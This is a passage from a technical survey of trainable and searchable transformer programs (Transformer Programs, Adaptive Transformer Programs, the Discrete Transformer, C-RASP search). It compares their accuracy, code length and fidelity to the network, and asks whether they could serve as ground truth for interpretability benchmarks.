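A *predicate matrix* determines which keys match which queries. It has a row for every query value, a column for every key value, and exactly one 1 in each row. If a head uses positions as both queries and keys, a 1 in row 5, column 4 makes position 5 read from position 4. The matrix can express "equal to" or "one less than", but not "less than", which needs several 1s in a row, so no single head can run the first line of the four-line sorting program. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several 1s per row in preliminary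 experiments, accuracy was similar but the programs were harder to understand.

The heads use *hard attention*, which reads from a single position. If several positions match, the head reads from the nearest one other than its own position. If none match, it reads the beginning-of-sequence token. The head always copies a single value, so it can't produce the mixtures that break some Tracr models, such as half a 3 and half a 2.

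Larger models also have numerical heads, which add up the values at all matching positions. When every value is 1, the sum is the number of matching positions, like RASP's selector width. Each MLP reads two variables and returns one categorical variable, so a lookup table describes it completely. If both inputs are categorical with eight values each, the table has 64 entries.

The last step is a linear classifier, which keeps ordinary real-valued weights. Each variable adds to or subtracts from the score of every possible answer, and the answer with the highest total is the output. The full program is therefore discrete code plus a table of weights.

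### Training all-or-nothing choices

Gradient descent makes small changes, but a gate can't move slightly from one variable to another. Trying every combination isn't practical either, because even the two-head model has about 2 × 10²² possible settings of its gates and predicate matrices.

Friedman and colleagues used a method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It gives each option *i* a trainable probability π*ᵢ*, then adds random noise *gᵢ* to the logarithm of that probability. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, for which picking the option with the highest total is the same as drawing an option at random with the given probabilities. Training replaces this pick with a smooth version:

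$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a single choice. Suppose a gate gives tokens a probability of 0.6 and positions 0.4, and the noise happens to be 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are −0.31 and −0.02, so positions wins this draw:

| Temperature | Weight on tokens | Weight on positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
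| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At a high temperature, the head reads a blend of both variables. No discrete program could do this, but the blend changes smoothly, so the gradient shows whether more weight on positions would reduce the error. At a low temperature, the head reads almost exactly one variable, but Jang and colleagues note that the gradients then vary widely from one draw to the next, so they start at a high temperature and gradually lower it. Friedman and colleagues lowered it from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data.

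The same method handles the rows of the predicate matrices and the choice of position in hard attention. Training minimises the average error over programs drawn from the current probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \Phi)}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\big[-\log p(y \mid w; \theta)\big]$$

Here Φ stands for the trainable parameters that determine the probabilities, θ for one sampled setting of the network, *w* for an input and *y* for its correct answer. Each training step uses one sample of θ.

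After training, a script keeps the most probable option for every choice. It turns each predicate matrix into a series of "if" statements and finds each MLP's table by trying every possible input. It then shortens the code by merging branches with the same result and deleting branches that can never run.

The code matches the network only after this final step. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, compared the two partway through one training run on addition. The network with blended choices got 90.5% of complete answers right, while the program extracted from the same point got all the answer digits right in only 14.2% of cases. A library therefore has to store the discrete network, because the code may not describe the blended network used during training.

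### Looking up the number after a letter

The two-head model learned a task with alternating letters and numbers. The input ends with a letter, and the model has to give the number that followed the same letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. With shorter names and most of the repetitive branches left out, the learned code is:

```
def rule_1(reader, source):              # both are positions
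    if reader in {0, 8}: return source == 7
    if reader in {1, 9}: return source == 0
    if reader == 2:      return source == 1
    # 3 reads from 2, and so on up to 7

previous = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, rule_1), tokens)

def rule_2(letter, before):
    if letter == "a":    return before == "a"
    # the same for b, c and d

answer   = aggregate(select_closest(previous, tokens, rule_2), tokens)
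```

The first head copies the token from one position back. The second uses the current letter as its query and the copied tokens as its keys, so it finds a position that comes just after the same letter and reads the number there:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| `previous` | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
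| `answer`, for letters | | start | | start | | 2 | | 1 |

The final "a" matches position 2, where `previous` is "a", and the head reads the 1 stored there. When a letter is new, nothing matches, so the head reads the start token, which the classifier can map to "unknown". Researchers had already found this pair of steps, called an *induction head*, in ordinary transformers. Friedman and colleagues trained five models and kept the one with the lowest test loss, which made no mistakes on the held-out inputs.

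They describe the first head as reading from the previous position, but in the code, position 9 reads from position 0 instead of position 8. This does no harm, because position 9 is the last position in the longest inputs and no later position can use its value. An exact label still has to include this exception.

### Seven algorithmic tasks

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger models on Weiss and colleagues' seven tasks. They tried several sizes, trained five models of each, and reported the test accuracy of the model that did best on separate validation data. Their accuracy counts each position in the output separately. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a wider range of sizes and also counted how often the complete answer was right. All figures are percentages:

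| Task | Example | Friedman and colleagues: positions right | Lee and colleagues: positions right | Lee and colleagues: complete answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram: how often each token occurs | abbc → 1221 | 100.0 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sort | cbab → abbc | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reverse | abbc → cbba | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Brackets, one kind |()) → PTPTF | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
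| Brackets, two kinds |(} → PTPF | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double histogram: how many different tokens occur equally often | abbc → 2112 | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Most frequent: tokens ordered by frequency | abbc → bac | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |

In the bracket tasks, T means the string so far is balanced, P means it could still become balanced, and F means it can't.

The "most frequent" program scores moderately well position by position, but it gets only about one in six complete answers right. The answer is often shorter than the input, and the usual scoring also counts the filler tokens that follow it.

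The inputs are very short, with up to 16 tokens for the bracket strings and up to 8 for the others, including the special start and end tokens. The sorting task therefore covers lists of at most six numbers, each from 0 to 4, and only 19,530 such lists exist. Friedman and colleagues report 20,000 different examples per task, so the sorting dataset must have been smaller than that, and it probably covered much of the input space.

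Accuracy fell when they raised the maximum length and the vocabulary to 16. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and in the hardest setting the gap exceeded 50 percentage points. The exceptions were the two histogram tasks, possibly because numerical heads have counting built in. The paper shows these results only as a chart, but Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues, in *Reproduction Blog*, give figures from their own runs, with the network sizes fixed at the paper's best values for short inputs:

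| Task | Vocabulary 8, length 8 | Vocabulary 8, length 16 | Vocabulary 16, length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 99.95 | 99.92 | 99.93 |
| Sort | 99.98 | 99.12 | 88.09 |
| Most frequent | 82.07 | 74.75 | 53.76 |
| Reverse | 99.74 | 62.84 | 42.06 |
| Double histogram | 64.11 | 81.74 | 71.30 |

More data helped only up to a point. In the hardest setting, accuracy on reversal rose from 36% with 5,000 examples to 55% with 50,000, then fell to 51% with 100,000.

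### Heuristics in readable code

To see how a program sorts, Friedman and colleagues examined a model with two layers and four heads per layer. It was over 99% accurate and translated into about 300 lines of Python, not counting the classifier's weights. Their best sorting model was larger and translated into 635 lines, after the script shortened the code from 1,503.

In the smaller program, one head in the first layer looks for a 1 in the list if its position is 1 or 2, and for a 4 if its position is between 3 and 6. If it finds that number, it raises the score for that number as the answer at that position. The list [2, 4, 1, 0, 3, 4] sorts to [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4], so this head supports the right answer at three positions and a wrong one at the other three, where the rest of the program has to outweigh it.

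This head relies on the fact that small numbers usually end up early in a sorted list and large ones late. It doesn't compare numbers or move them into place. Friedman and colleagues found that the learned programs mix fragile rules of thumb like this one with more sensible strategies, including steps that combine heads from different layers.

Such programs fail in ways that the four-line sorting program can't. Lee and colleagues' sorting program sorted every sampled test list correctly, but it turned a list of six 3s into [1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. The four-line program only moves numbers, so it would never output a 1 that wasn't in the list.

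Some steps in the bracket programs are much easier to follow. In the program for two kinds of brackets, one head copies the previous token, and an MLP returns the value 13 if the previous and current tokens form "(}" or "{)", which makes the string invalid. A head in the next layer then reads any earlier 13, so this information also reaches later positions. These steps detect a wrong closing bracket only directly after the opening one. Other parts of the program have to catch errors like the one in "({}}", where the last bracket doesn't match the first. The code has an exception here too, because at position 3 the second-layer head looks for the value 4 instead of 13.

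When Friedman and colleagues removed all numerical variables, accuracy fell to 83% on the histogram task and 56% on the double histogram task, but stayed above 99% on sorting and on both bracket tasks, which people would normally solve by counting unmatched brackets. A task's name is therefore a poor guide to the algorithm inside the network, even when one method seems obvious to people.

Rules tied to particular positions may also explain why many programs do poorly on longer inputs. *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, the student reproduction by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, tested programs on inputs longer than any in their training data. The histogram programs did about as well as they had on the training lengths, but most of the others lost accuracy. Computing a histogram only requires comparing tokens, which works the same way at every position.

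### Names in news articles

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on ordinary text to do *named entity recognition*, which means marking the words in a sentence that belong to names of people, organisations, places or other entities. They used Reuters news articles and limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most common words.

One dimension for every word would make the variables far too large, so the model describes each word with a few learned categorical variables. The best program used four variables with 32 values each. The standard score for this task is F1, which combines precision (the share of marked names that are correct) and recall (the share of real names that the model finds):

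| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The baseline does not use the rest of the sentence, so the program's higher score shows that it uses context. The code shows that one head copies a variable from the previous word, and one value of that variable covers words such as "at" and "In". When that value appears, the classifier raises the score for a place name. This helps separate places from organisations, which models often confuse.

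The Transformer Program's win over the standard transformer is less informative. Both were small networks trained on about 14,000 sentences, and each result is the best of three runs on the validation data. The program's restrictions may have limited overfitting.

Results for classifying whole texts provide even less evidence about attention. On three of the four datasets, the Transformer Program scored at most 1.2 points above a model that uses only which words occur, not their order. On the fourth, which involves sorting questions by the type of answer they need, it scored 85.6%, compared with 74.8% for that simpler model and 88.6% for the standard transformer.

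The learned word variables also make the code harder to read. One value covers "Australia", "France" and "Spain", a group that is easy to name. Another covers "Bank", "York" and "Commission", along with the markers for the start and end of a sentence. Code that uses such a value describes exactly what the network does, but the reader has to look through a word list to find out what the value means.

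### An exact label can still be a complicated one

Transformer Programs suit a library mainly because their code accounts for everything the discrete network does, including its mistakes. Lee and colleagues found such a mistake in a histogram program that had scored 100% on sampled tests. Given seven 4s, it should output 7 at every position, but it outputs 6. The code shows that the attention head counts to seven correctly. The classifier, however, has no label for 7 because no training example needed one. Only 6 of the 335,922 possible inputs contain the same token seven times, so random examples easily miss them.

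An accurate label for this network would be "count each token, but answer at most 6". Lee and colleagues then added training examples with high counts, and all five retrained models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

The histogram program is simple enough for such a one-line label, but the program for ordering tokens by frequency isn't. For the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the answer should be [4, 3, 1], but one program gave [4, 4, 1]. Lee and colleagues traced the second position. One head had correctly counted four 4s, but the classifier's weights turned this count into evidence for the wrong answer:

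| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| the count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

This explains the mistake on one input. The whole program has 96 heads and MLPs and 2,145 lines of code, and Lee and colleagues did not work out how it orders tokens in general. Oosterlaar and colleagues found even the 300-line sorting program hard to follow, although they had little experience with RASP.

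Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that large programs can be complicated and unintuitive. They suggest reading such a program as a collection of features, each understandable on its own, rather than as one algorithm. Programmers can also run the code in a debugger, stop it at any line and inspect the variables.

Researchers can therefore check narrow claims against the code, such as which variable a head reads, which positions it matches or what an MLP returns for a given input. Broader claims, such as "the network sorts by counting smaller numbers", are harder to check because researchers must first understand several hundred lines of code and a table of weights. With a short handwritten program, they can check both kinds of claim.

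Researchers also can't choose the algorithm, so training on sorted lists may produce rules of thumb when they need a two-step sort. Across models for the seven tasks, about 80% of first-layer categorical heads used positions for their queries, and about the same share used them for their keys. A library built this way would therefore contain more heads that look up fixed places in the input than heads that compare tokens.

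The networks also differ from ordinary transformers. Their attention is all-or-nothing, and their numerical heads add values instead of averaging them. Their variables never share dimensions, so the networks can't show superposition.

Transformer Programs are quick to train, however. Friedman and colleagues trained each model for their seven tasks in 5 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 models for nine tasks in an estimated 260 to 415 processor hours, or roughly 7 to 12 minutes each, whereas most InterpBench networks took between one and eight hours. A library could therefore include hundreds of networks for each task, each with its own exact code. But if a test requires networks known to share an algorithm, as Sun and Toneva's did, someone would still have to work out which programs implement the same one.

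### Whether training is the bottleneck

The failures on longer inputs could mean that no Transformer Program of that size can do the task, or that one exists but training doesn't find it. Friedman and colleagues think the main problem is training, because people can write perfect Transformer Programs for many of the tasks on which training fails. They acknowledge that hard attention also limits what a program can express.

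They tested this on reversal, with a vocabulary and maximum length of 16. A program with two heads and an MLP is enough:

```
end    = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, key is the end token), positions)
target = end - positions
output = aggregate(select(target, positions, ==), tokens)
```

For the input a, b, c, the letters are at positions 1 to 3 and the end token is at position 4. The letters' targets are 3, 2 and 1, so the last line puts c first and a last.

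Friedman and colleagues set parts of a network to this solution by hand before training and left the rest random. Training always had to find the MLP's table and the classifier. The table shows what else it had to find, and the accuracy in three runs:

| Also left to training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| which variables the MLP reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| the first head's predicate matrix | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
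| which variables the first head reads | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| the second head's predicate matrix | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| which variables the second head reads | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| all of these | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

The network can express the solution, and training finds the MLP's part without much trouble, but attention is harder. When the first head's predicate matrix was left random, one run reached 99.1%, and the other two were close to the worst run with everything set by hand. Friedman and colleagues' conclusion that a single random attention component is enough to make training fail is therefore too strong for that matrix.

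The argument is less certain for other tasks, because a handwritten program may not fit in the networks that were trained. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs for six of the seven tasks, all except the double histogram. Their programs for the bracket tasks use six layers, while Friedman and colleagues used at most three. Their program for ordering tokens by frequency needs a lookup table that grows roughly as *N*^*V* for length *N* and *V* different tokens, which is about 260,000 entries for a length of 8 and six different tokens. The table also reads many variables at once, whereas each trained MLP reads only two. Smaller solutions to this task may exist, so nobody knows whether the trained networks could have fit one.

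Larger models still made errors on the bracket tasks. Lee and colleagues trained six-layer models, and the best of five got 2.5% of complete answers wrong with one kind of bracket and 3.5% with two.

Lee and colleagues' clearest evidence that training is a bottleneck comes from the double histogram. After they improved the training examples, five networks of the same size all got more than 99.8% of complete answers right while their choices were still blended. As the temperature fell and the choices became discrete, four lost accuracy and finished at 96.9%, 92.1%, 77.3% and 32.0%. The fifth finished at 100%, and they found no errors when they checked inputs of up to seven tokens, so an accurate discrete program was possible at that size.

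## Later trainable programs: three successors

Transformer Programs have two main weaknesses. They can lose accuracy when training turns blended choices into single ones, and their code is often hundreds of lines long. Adaptive Transformer Programs keep the original design but change the attention heads and the training. The Discrete Transformer works with plain numbers, and short formulas describe the trained network. A search tool for C-RASP, a counting-based variant of RASP, finds programs from examples without training a network.

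### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, made three changes to Friedman and colleagues' method. One concerns the way training settles on a single option. The softmax formula never gives an option a weight of exactly 0. An alternative called *sparsemax* does, once another option is far enough ahead. If the noisy totals of two options differ by *D* and the temperature is τ, sparsemax gives the weaker option a weight of

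$$\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{D}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

In the earlier example of a gate that chooses between tokens and positions, the totals differ by 0.29 in favour of positions:

| Temperature | Weight on tokens, softmax | Weight on tokens, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Training starts with softmax, which keeps all the options in play, and shifts gradually to sparsemax as the temperature falls.

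The second change adds a partner to each categorical head. The partner scores matches on a continuous scale, as ordinary attention does, and a gate *g* between 0 and 1 blends the two attention patterns:

$$A = g\,A_{\text{cat}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}$$

A small network sets *g* according to how much the categorical pattern differs from a reference pattern. The reference starts out uniform and shifts towards the categorical head's top choice as the temperature falls, placing more than 99% of its weight there by the end of training. If the categorical head also puts nearly all its weight on one position by then, the difference is close to 0 for every input, so the gate is nearly constant and can no longer respond to uncertainty.

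Lai-Dang and colleagues extract code with almost the same conversion procedure as Friedman and colleagues, and the printed programs contain ordinary matching rules but no gates. Unless the gate ends up close to 1, the partner still influences the network in a way that the code leaves out. They do not report the final gate values or any comparison of the code's outputs with the network's. The exact match between code and network that makes Transformer Programs suitable as ground truth is therefore unproven for the adaptive version.

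The third change makes the numerical heads add a position-dependent amount to each value before summing. With eight positions, the original head can return only nine counts, from 0 to 8. The new head can return up to 256 different sums, one for each set of matching positions. These sums give later layers more information but are no longer simple counts.

#### Shorter code, similar accuracy

Lai-Dang and colleagues retrained the original Transformer Programs for comparison. Accuracies are percentages:

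| Task | Original, as first reported | Original, retrained | Adaptive | Lines of code, retrained | Lines of code, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.74 | 99.99 | 859 | 779 |
| Histogram | 100.0 | 99.94 | 99.95 | 199 | 189 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 66.78 | 91.81 | 586 | 513 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.98 | 99.86 | 945 | 895 |
| Most frequent | 75.69 | 76.44 | 80.80 | 1,334 | 894 |
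| Brackets, one kind | 99.30 | 99.69 | 99.93 | 1,297 | 1,086 |
| Brackets, two kinds | 99.09 | 97.98 | 98.14 | 1,316 | 1,065 |

The largest gain, 25 points on the double histogram, depends on a weak baseline. Friedman and colleagues' own model scored higher than the adaptive one, although the datasets may differ, since Sochirca and colleagues also got a low score when they retrained the original. On the "most frequent" task, the original design beat the adaptive score when Lee and colleagues searched more widely over network sizes. The new modules may therefore add little beyond what such a search would achieve.

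The evidence for an improvement is stronger on longer inputs. With a vocabulary and maximum length of 16, the adaptive programs reversed lists with 59% accuracy, compared with 42% for the original in Sochirca and colleagues' runs. But both had about 88% accuracy on sorting.

Lai-Dang and colleagues trained models for the "most frequent" task with each combination of the three changes to separate their effects. Sparsemax alone cut the code from 1,334 lines to 920 but lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 73.6%. The gated heads alone cut the code to 896 lines and raised accuracy to 77.3%. All three changes together gave the highest accuracy, 80.8%.

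The F1 score on named entity recognition was 75.1, compared with 75.8 for the original. The adaptive programs were slightly less accurate on three of the four text classification datasets, but much shorter on some of them. The code for sorting questions by type shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%.

Shorter code is not always easier to understand. This is the rule for one head in the adaptive double histogram program, slightly abridged:

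```
def rule(reader, source):                 # both are positions
    if reader in {0, 3, 4}: return source == 7
    if reader in {1, 2, 5}: return source == 6
    if reader == 6:         return source == 1
    if reader == 7:         return source == 0
```

This rule is shorter than the corresponding one in the retrained original, which has seven branches. But the task is to count how many different tokens occur equally often, and it is unclear from the rule why positions 0, 3 and 4 should all read from position 7.

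### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aimed for programs short enough to read as formulas. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number. Each module selects its inputs from the list of variables computed so far and adds one new variable to it.

The design separates moving information from computing with it. An attention head copies a number unchanged from a single position. An MLP takes two numbers from the same position and returns one. A weighted sum of the variables then gives the answer. Training uses Lai-Dang and colleagues' mixture of softmax and sparsemax, and makes the choices discrete by lowering the temperature from 10.0 to 0.1.

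#### From modules to formulas

After training, Zhang and colleagues run the network on validation data and describe each module separately. They test whether each attention head reads from a fixed distance back, such as the previous position, or reads the largest or smallest of the last few values. A head fits one of these hypotheses if its attention matches the predicted pattern often enough. Some heads fit neither, but their outputs had no meaningful effect on the answer in these experiments.

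They record each MLP's inputs and outputs and use *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits the data. Their software, PySR, repeatedly changes candidate formulas and keeps the better ones. A script then works backwards from the answer, replacing each variable with its formula and dropping variables with very small weights.

One network learned to return 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. With rounded coefficients and two copies of the previous bit merged, the extracted program is:

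```
previous = the bit one position back
mixed    = 3.57 * (previous - 0.41) * (current - 0.41) - 0.61
output   = -0.56 * mixed + 0.17 * current + 0.17 * previous
```

| Current | Previous | `mixed` | `output` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

Multiplying out the brackets gives almost exactly *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, where *x* and *y* are the two bits. This is a standard way to write the operation as arithmetic.

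#### Which tasks it solves

The benchmark has 24 tasks with whole-number answers and five with continuous ones. The extracted programs solved 20 of the 24 perfectly, including sums, maximums, bit operations and simulations of simple mechanics. On the other four, they scored 99% for binary addition, 98% for checking brackets, 67% for binary division by 3 and 2% for simulating motion in a magnetic field. MIPS, an earlier method for extracting programs from recurrent networks, solved 21 of the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues had left out MIPS tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express, such as checking whether a string of bits is a palindrome.

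MIPS can't handle the five continuous tasks, because it converts a network's internal values to whole numbers. The Discrete Transformer's typical error on them ranged from 0.0000004 for an exponential moving average to 0.009 for the height of a falling object. The other three tasks were a linear drop, a quadratic drop and a damped oscillator.

Most of the failures seem to come from training rather than extraction. The extracted programs' typical error was 0.469 for division by 3 and 10.6 for the magnetic task. These figures match the square roots of the networks' training losses, so the networks had probably not learned the tasks. The match also suggests that the reported errors compare the programs with the correct answers. If so, they don't directly measure how well a program agrees with its network, which is the figure a library needs. When a program and its network are both almost always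 right, they must agree on nearly all the tested inputs, but for the magnetic task we can't tell whether the code reproduces the network's mistakes.

Some tasks are also easier than they sound. For a cumulative sum, the network receives its inputs followed by the earlier totals, so it only has to add the next number to the last total. The extracted program reads that number from exactly nine positions back, which works because every input has ten numbers. With 20 numbers, it would have to read from 19 positions back, so the program is correct only for the length used in training.

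#### Steering the algorithm

Researchers can influence which algorithm the network learns by removing some of its parts. For the maximum of the last two numbers, the network normally uses an MLP to calculate

$$\max(x, y) = y + \max(0,\ x - y)$$

When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. A library could include both networks to test whether an interpretability method detects different mechanisms behind the same behaviour.

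They also extended the system to average all the numbers so far, by letting attention stay soft and adding averaging to the permitted operations. The program's typical error was 0.0003. TracrBench's prompt rules out heads that average, so networks like this one could fill a gap in the existing libraries.

Larger networks produced longer programs because several heads often learned to copy the same number. The programs varied from 22 to 124 lines across three tasks and a range of network sizes. A small penalty on the output weights removed much of the repetition. In a four-layer network that adds the last two numbers, the penalty cut the program from 78 lines to 22.

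### Searching for C-RASP programs

A C-RASP program reads a string and accepts or rejects it. Each rule gives every position either a true/false value or a number, such as how many positions so far satisfy an earlier rule. The value of the last rule at the end of the string is the answer. This program accepts balanced brackets:

```
opens   = count of "(" so far
closes  = count of ")" so far
bad     = opens < closes
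errors  = count of bad so far
output  = (errors == 0) and (opens == closes)
```

For the string "())(", the values are:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opens` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| `closes` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `bad` | F | F | T | F |
| `errors` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal at the end, but the program rejects the string because a bracket closed too early.

A search tool from 2026 finds such programs by *simulated annealing*. The user fixes the number of rules and the largest constant, and supplies 1,000 strings labelled "accept" or "reject". At each step, the tool changes one rule and scores the new program, with a large penalty for each wrong label and smaller ones for length and unused rules. It always keeps a change that doesn't worsen the score, and keeps one that worsens it by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where the temperature *T* mostly falls during the search.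 Early on, this lets the search escape from programs that no single change can improve.

The tool found programs that made no errors on the examples for 17 of 22 languages, in 1 to 80 seconds each. Its developers attribute the five failures to the limits of C-RASP, which is plausible for four of them. The fifth language contains strings in which a, b, c, d and e occur in that order, possibly with other letters between them. The developers print a correct 20-rule C-RASP program for it, so that failure came from the search rather than from the limits of C-RASP.

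#### Proving that two programs agree

The tool can also compare two programs on strings of every length, which testing cannot do. It translates them into Lustre, a language for programs that process streams of data, and turns each count into a running total. It then runs Kind 2, a *model checker*, which tries to prove that a property holds for every input. If the programs disagree, Kind 2 can return a string on which they differ, and the search adds it to the examples.

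The developers used this loop to look for shorter versions of given programs. It produced provably equivalent programs for 15 of the 22 languages, in about 11 to 200 seconds each. In a second test, the program had to fit labelled examples and accept only strings allowed by a given partial specification. The search found such programs for 11 languages.

No tool can settle every such comparison. The main theorem of *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) is that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts at least one string. The proof converts systems of equations into programs that accept a string only if the equations have a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a solution exists. No algorithm can always decide whether two programs are equivalent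 either, because one of them could be a program that rejects every string.

The result already applies to programs that count the results of other counts, as the bracket program does with `errors`. Any proof Kind 2 finds is still valid, but for some pairs of programs Kind 2 must run forever or give up. Testing can't replace the missing proofs, because no formula can give a length up to which testing is always enough. Yang and colleagues show that such a length exists for a restricted version of C-RASP, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

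A proof of equivalence also doesn't show that the program it starts from is correct. The developers describe one benchmark language as strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the program they print checks for at least as many b's as a's. Another program is supposed to check for an a but checks for a b. If the tool used these programs as specifications, it would have proved its results equivalent to the wrong languages.

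#### Speed compared with training

The developers also trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on longer ones:

| Language | Search (seconds) | Transformer training (minutes) | Transformer accuracy at lengths 101–150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 6.0 | 3.2 | 97.7 |
| Brackets at most 2 deep | 2.3 | 4.9 | 66.8 |
| Brackets at most 4 deep | 1.3 | 10.3 | 68.1 |
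| Even number of a's, no other letters | 1.6 | 17.7 | 53.2 |
| a's, then b's, then a's, then b's | 9.3 | 17.2 | 49.9 |

Across the nine languages that clearly appear in both experiments, the search was about 30 to 700 times faster. The comparison favours the search, which was given examples of up to 100 symbols and the number of rules to use. The transformers may also have been poorly tuned, since on the last language in the table they reached only 66% even at the lengths they trained on.

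### What they could contribute to a library

| | Adaptive Transformer Programs | Discrete Transformer | C-RASP search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | up to 16 symbols, or 64 words of text | 10 numbers | examples of up to 100 symbols, proofs for all lengths |
| Program length | 101 to 1,954 lines | 22 to 124 lines in the size tests | 2 to 20 rules in the printed benchmark programs |
| Does the program match a network? | not shown for the gated heads | approximately, on tested inputs | the search produces no network |

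The Discrete Transformer is the most promising source of trained networks with readable labels. But its extracted programs only approximate the networks, so researchers would have to compare the two on many inputs before using a program as ground truth. For the adaptive programs, they would also have to check whether removing the gates changes the outputs. Friedman and colleagues' original method avoids both problems but produces longer code.

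The C-RASP search produces the shortest programs and the strongest proofs, but someone would still have to compile the programs into transformers, which can in principle be done exactly. Compiling each shortened program and its original would also give two networks with the same behaviour but different mechanisms. The collection would be narrow, though, because every program only accepts or rejects a string.

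Researchers can also compile only part of a network. Cajal, the language introduced in *Compiling to transformers* (2026), lets them place a compiled program inside a transformer and then train the transformer by gradient descent. They know what the compiled part does but have no ground-truth description of the rest.

Nobody appears to have released the results of any of these systems as a collection for testing interpretability methods.

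## What RASP and its rival languages can express

The libraries described so far mostly contain small tasks such as counting, sorting and reversing a list. It is tempting to blame RASP for this, but three different limits play a part: what programmers can write in RASP, which programs Tracr accepts, and which programs the authors of a library chose to write. Averages show the difference:

| Task | In RASP | In Tracr | Under TracrBench's prompt |
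|---|---|---|---|
| find the fraction of "x" tokens so far by averaging | yes | yes | no |
| average all the numbers so far | yes | only with a separate head for each possible number | no |
| put 70% of one head's attention on the previous token and 30% on the one before | no | no | no |

Bracket checking is missing from TracrBench purely because of the authors' choices, since Tracr can compile it.

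### What RASP leaves out

Lindner and colleagues discuss where RASP and Tracr fall short of real transformers, and two of these limitations come from RASP itself. Selectors are yes/no, so a head cannot give more weight to one selected position than another. A program also returns one definite value at each position, whereas a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Many components of language models only make certain tokens more or less likely, which RASP cannot express.

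Yes/no selectors restrict attention patterns more than they restrict results. Suppose a head gives every "x" three times as much weight as any other token. On the input x, a, a, the weights are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If the values at these positions are 10, 20 and 30, the head returns 16. A RASP program can reach the same number without graded attention:

```
weight = 3 if tokens == "x", else 1
top    = aggregate(everything, weight * value)
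bottom = aggregate(everything, weight)
result = top / bottom
```

Here `top` is 80/3 and `bottom` is 5/3, so the result is 16. But the heads in this program attend evenly to every position, and the MLP layers do the weighting. As an answer key for the original head, the program would produce the right output by the wrong mechanism. Tracr would also fail to compile it correctly, because the heads average numbers other than 0 and 1.

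A programmer can handle probabilities in a similar way, by keeping a score for each candidate token in an ordinary variable, letting several steps raise or lower it, and returning the candidate with the highest score. The output contains only that candidate, so an experiment that measures small changes in a token's probability would detect nothing unless the highest-scoring candidate changed.

RASP programs never mention dimensions, so the rule that every variable has its own dimensions comes from Tracr. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream would make the variables harder to read off. But the variables would still be at right angles to each other, so rotation would not produce superposition.

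### Where RASP is too generous

RASP also permits things that real transformers may not be able to do. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, identify three assumptions behind it:

- Attention can ignore some positions completely and average exactly over the rest.
- A selector can use any comparison of two values, although a real head has to work with the dot product of a query and a key.
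- An MLP layer can compute any computable function.

The last assumption is so strong that, together with exact averaging, it makes almost every task possible. This program packs a whole string of bits into one number:

```
packed = aggregate(everything, tokens * 2^indices) * length
output = any function of packed and length
```

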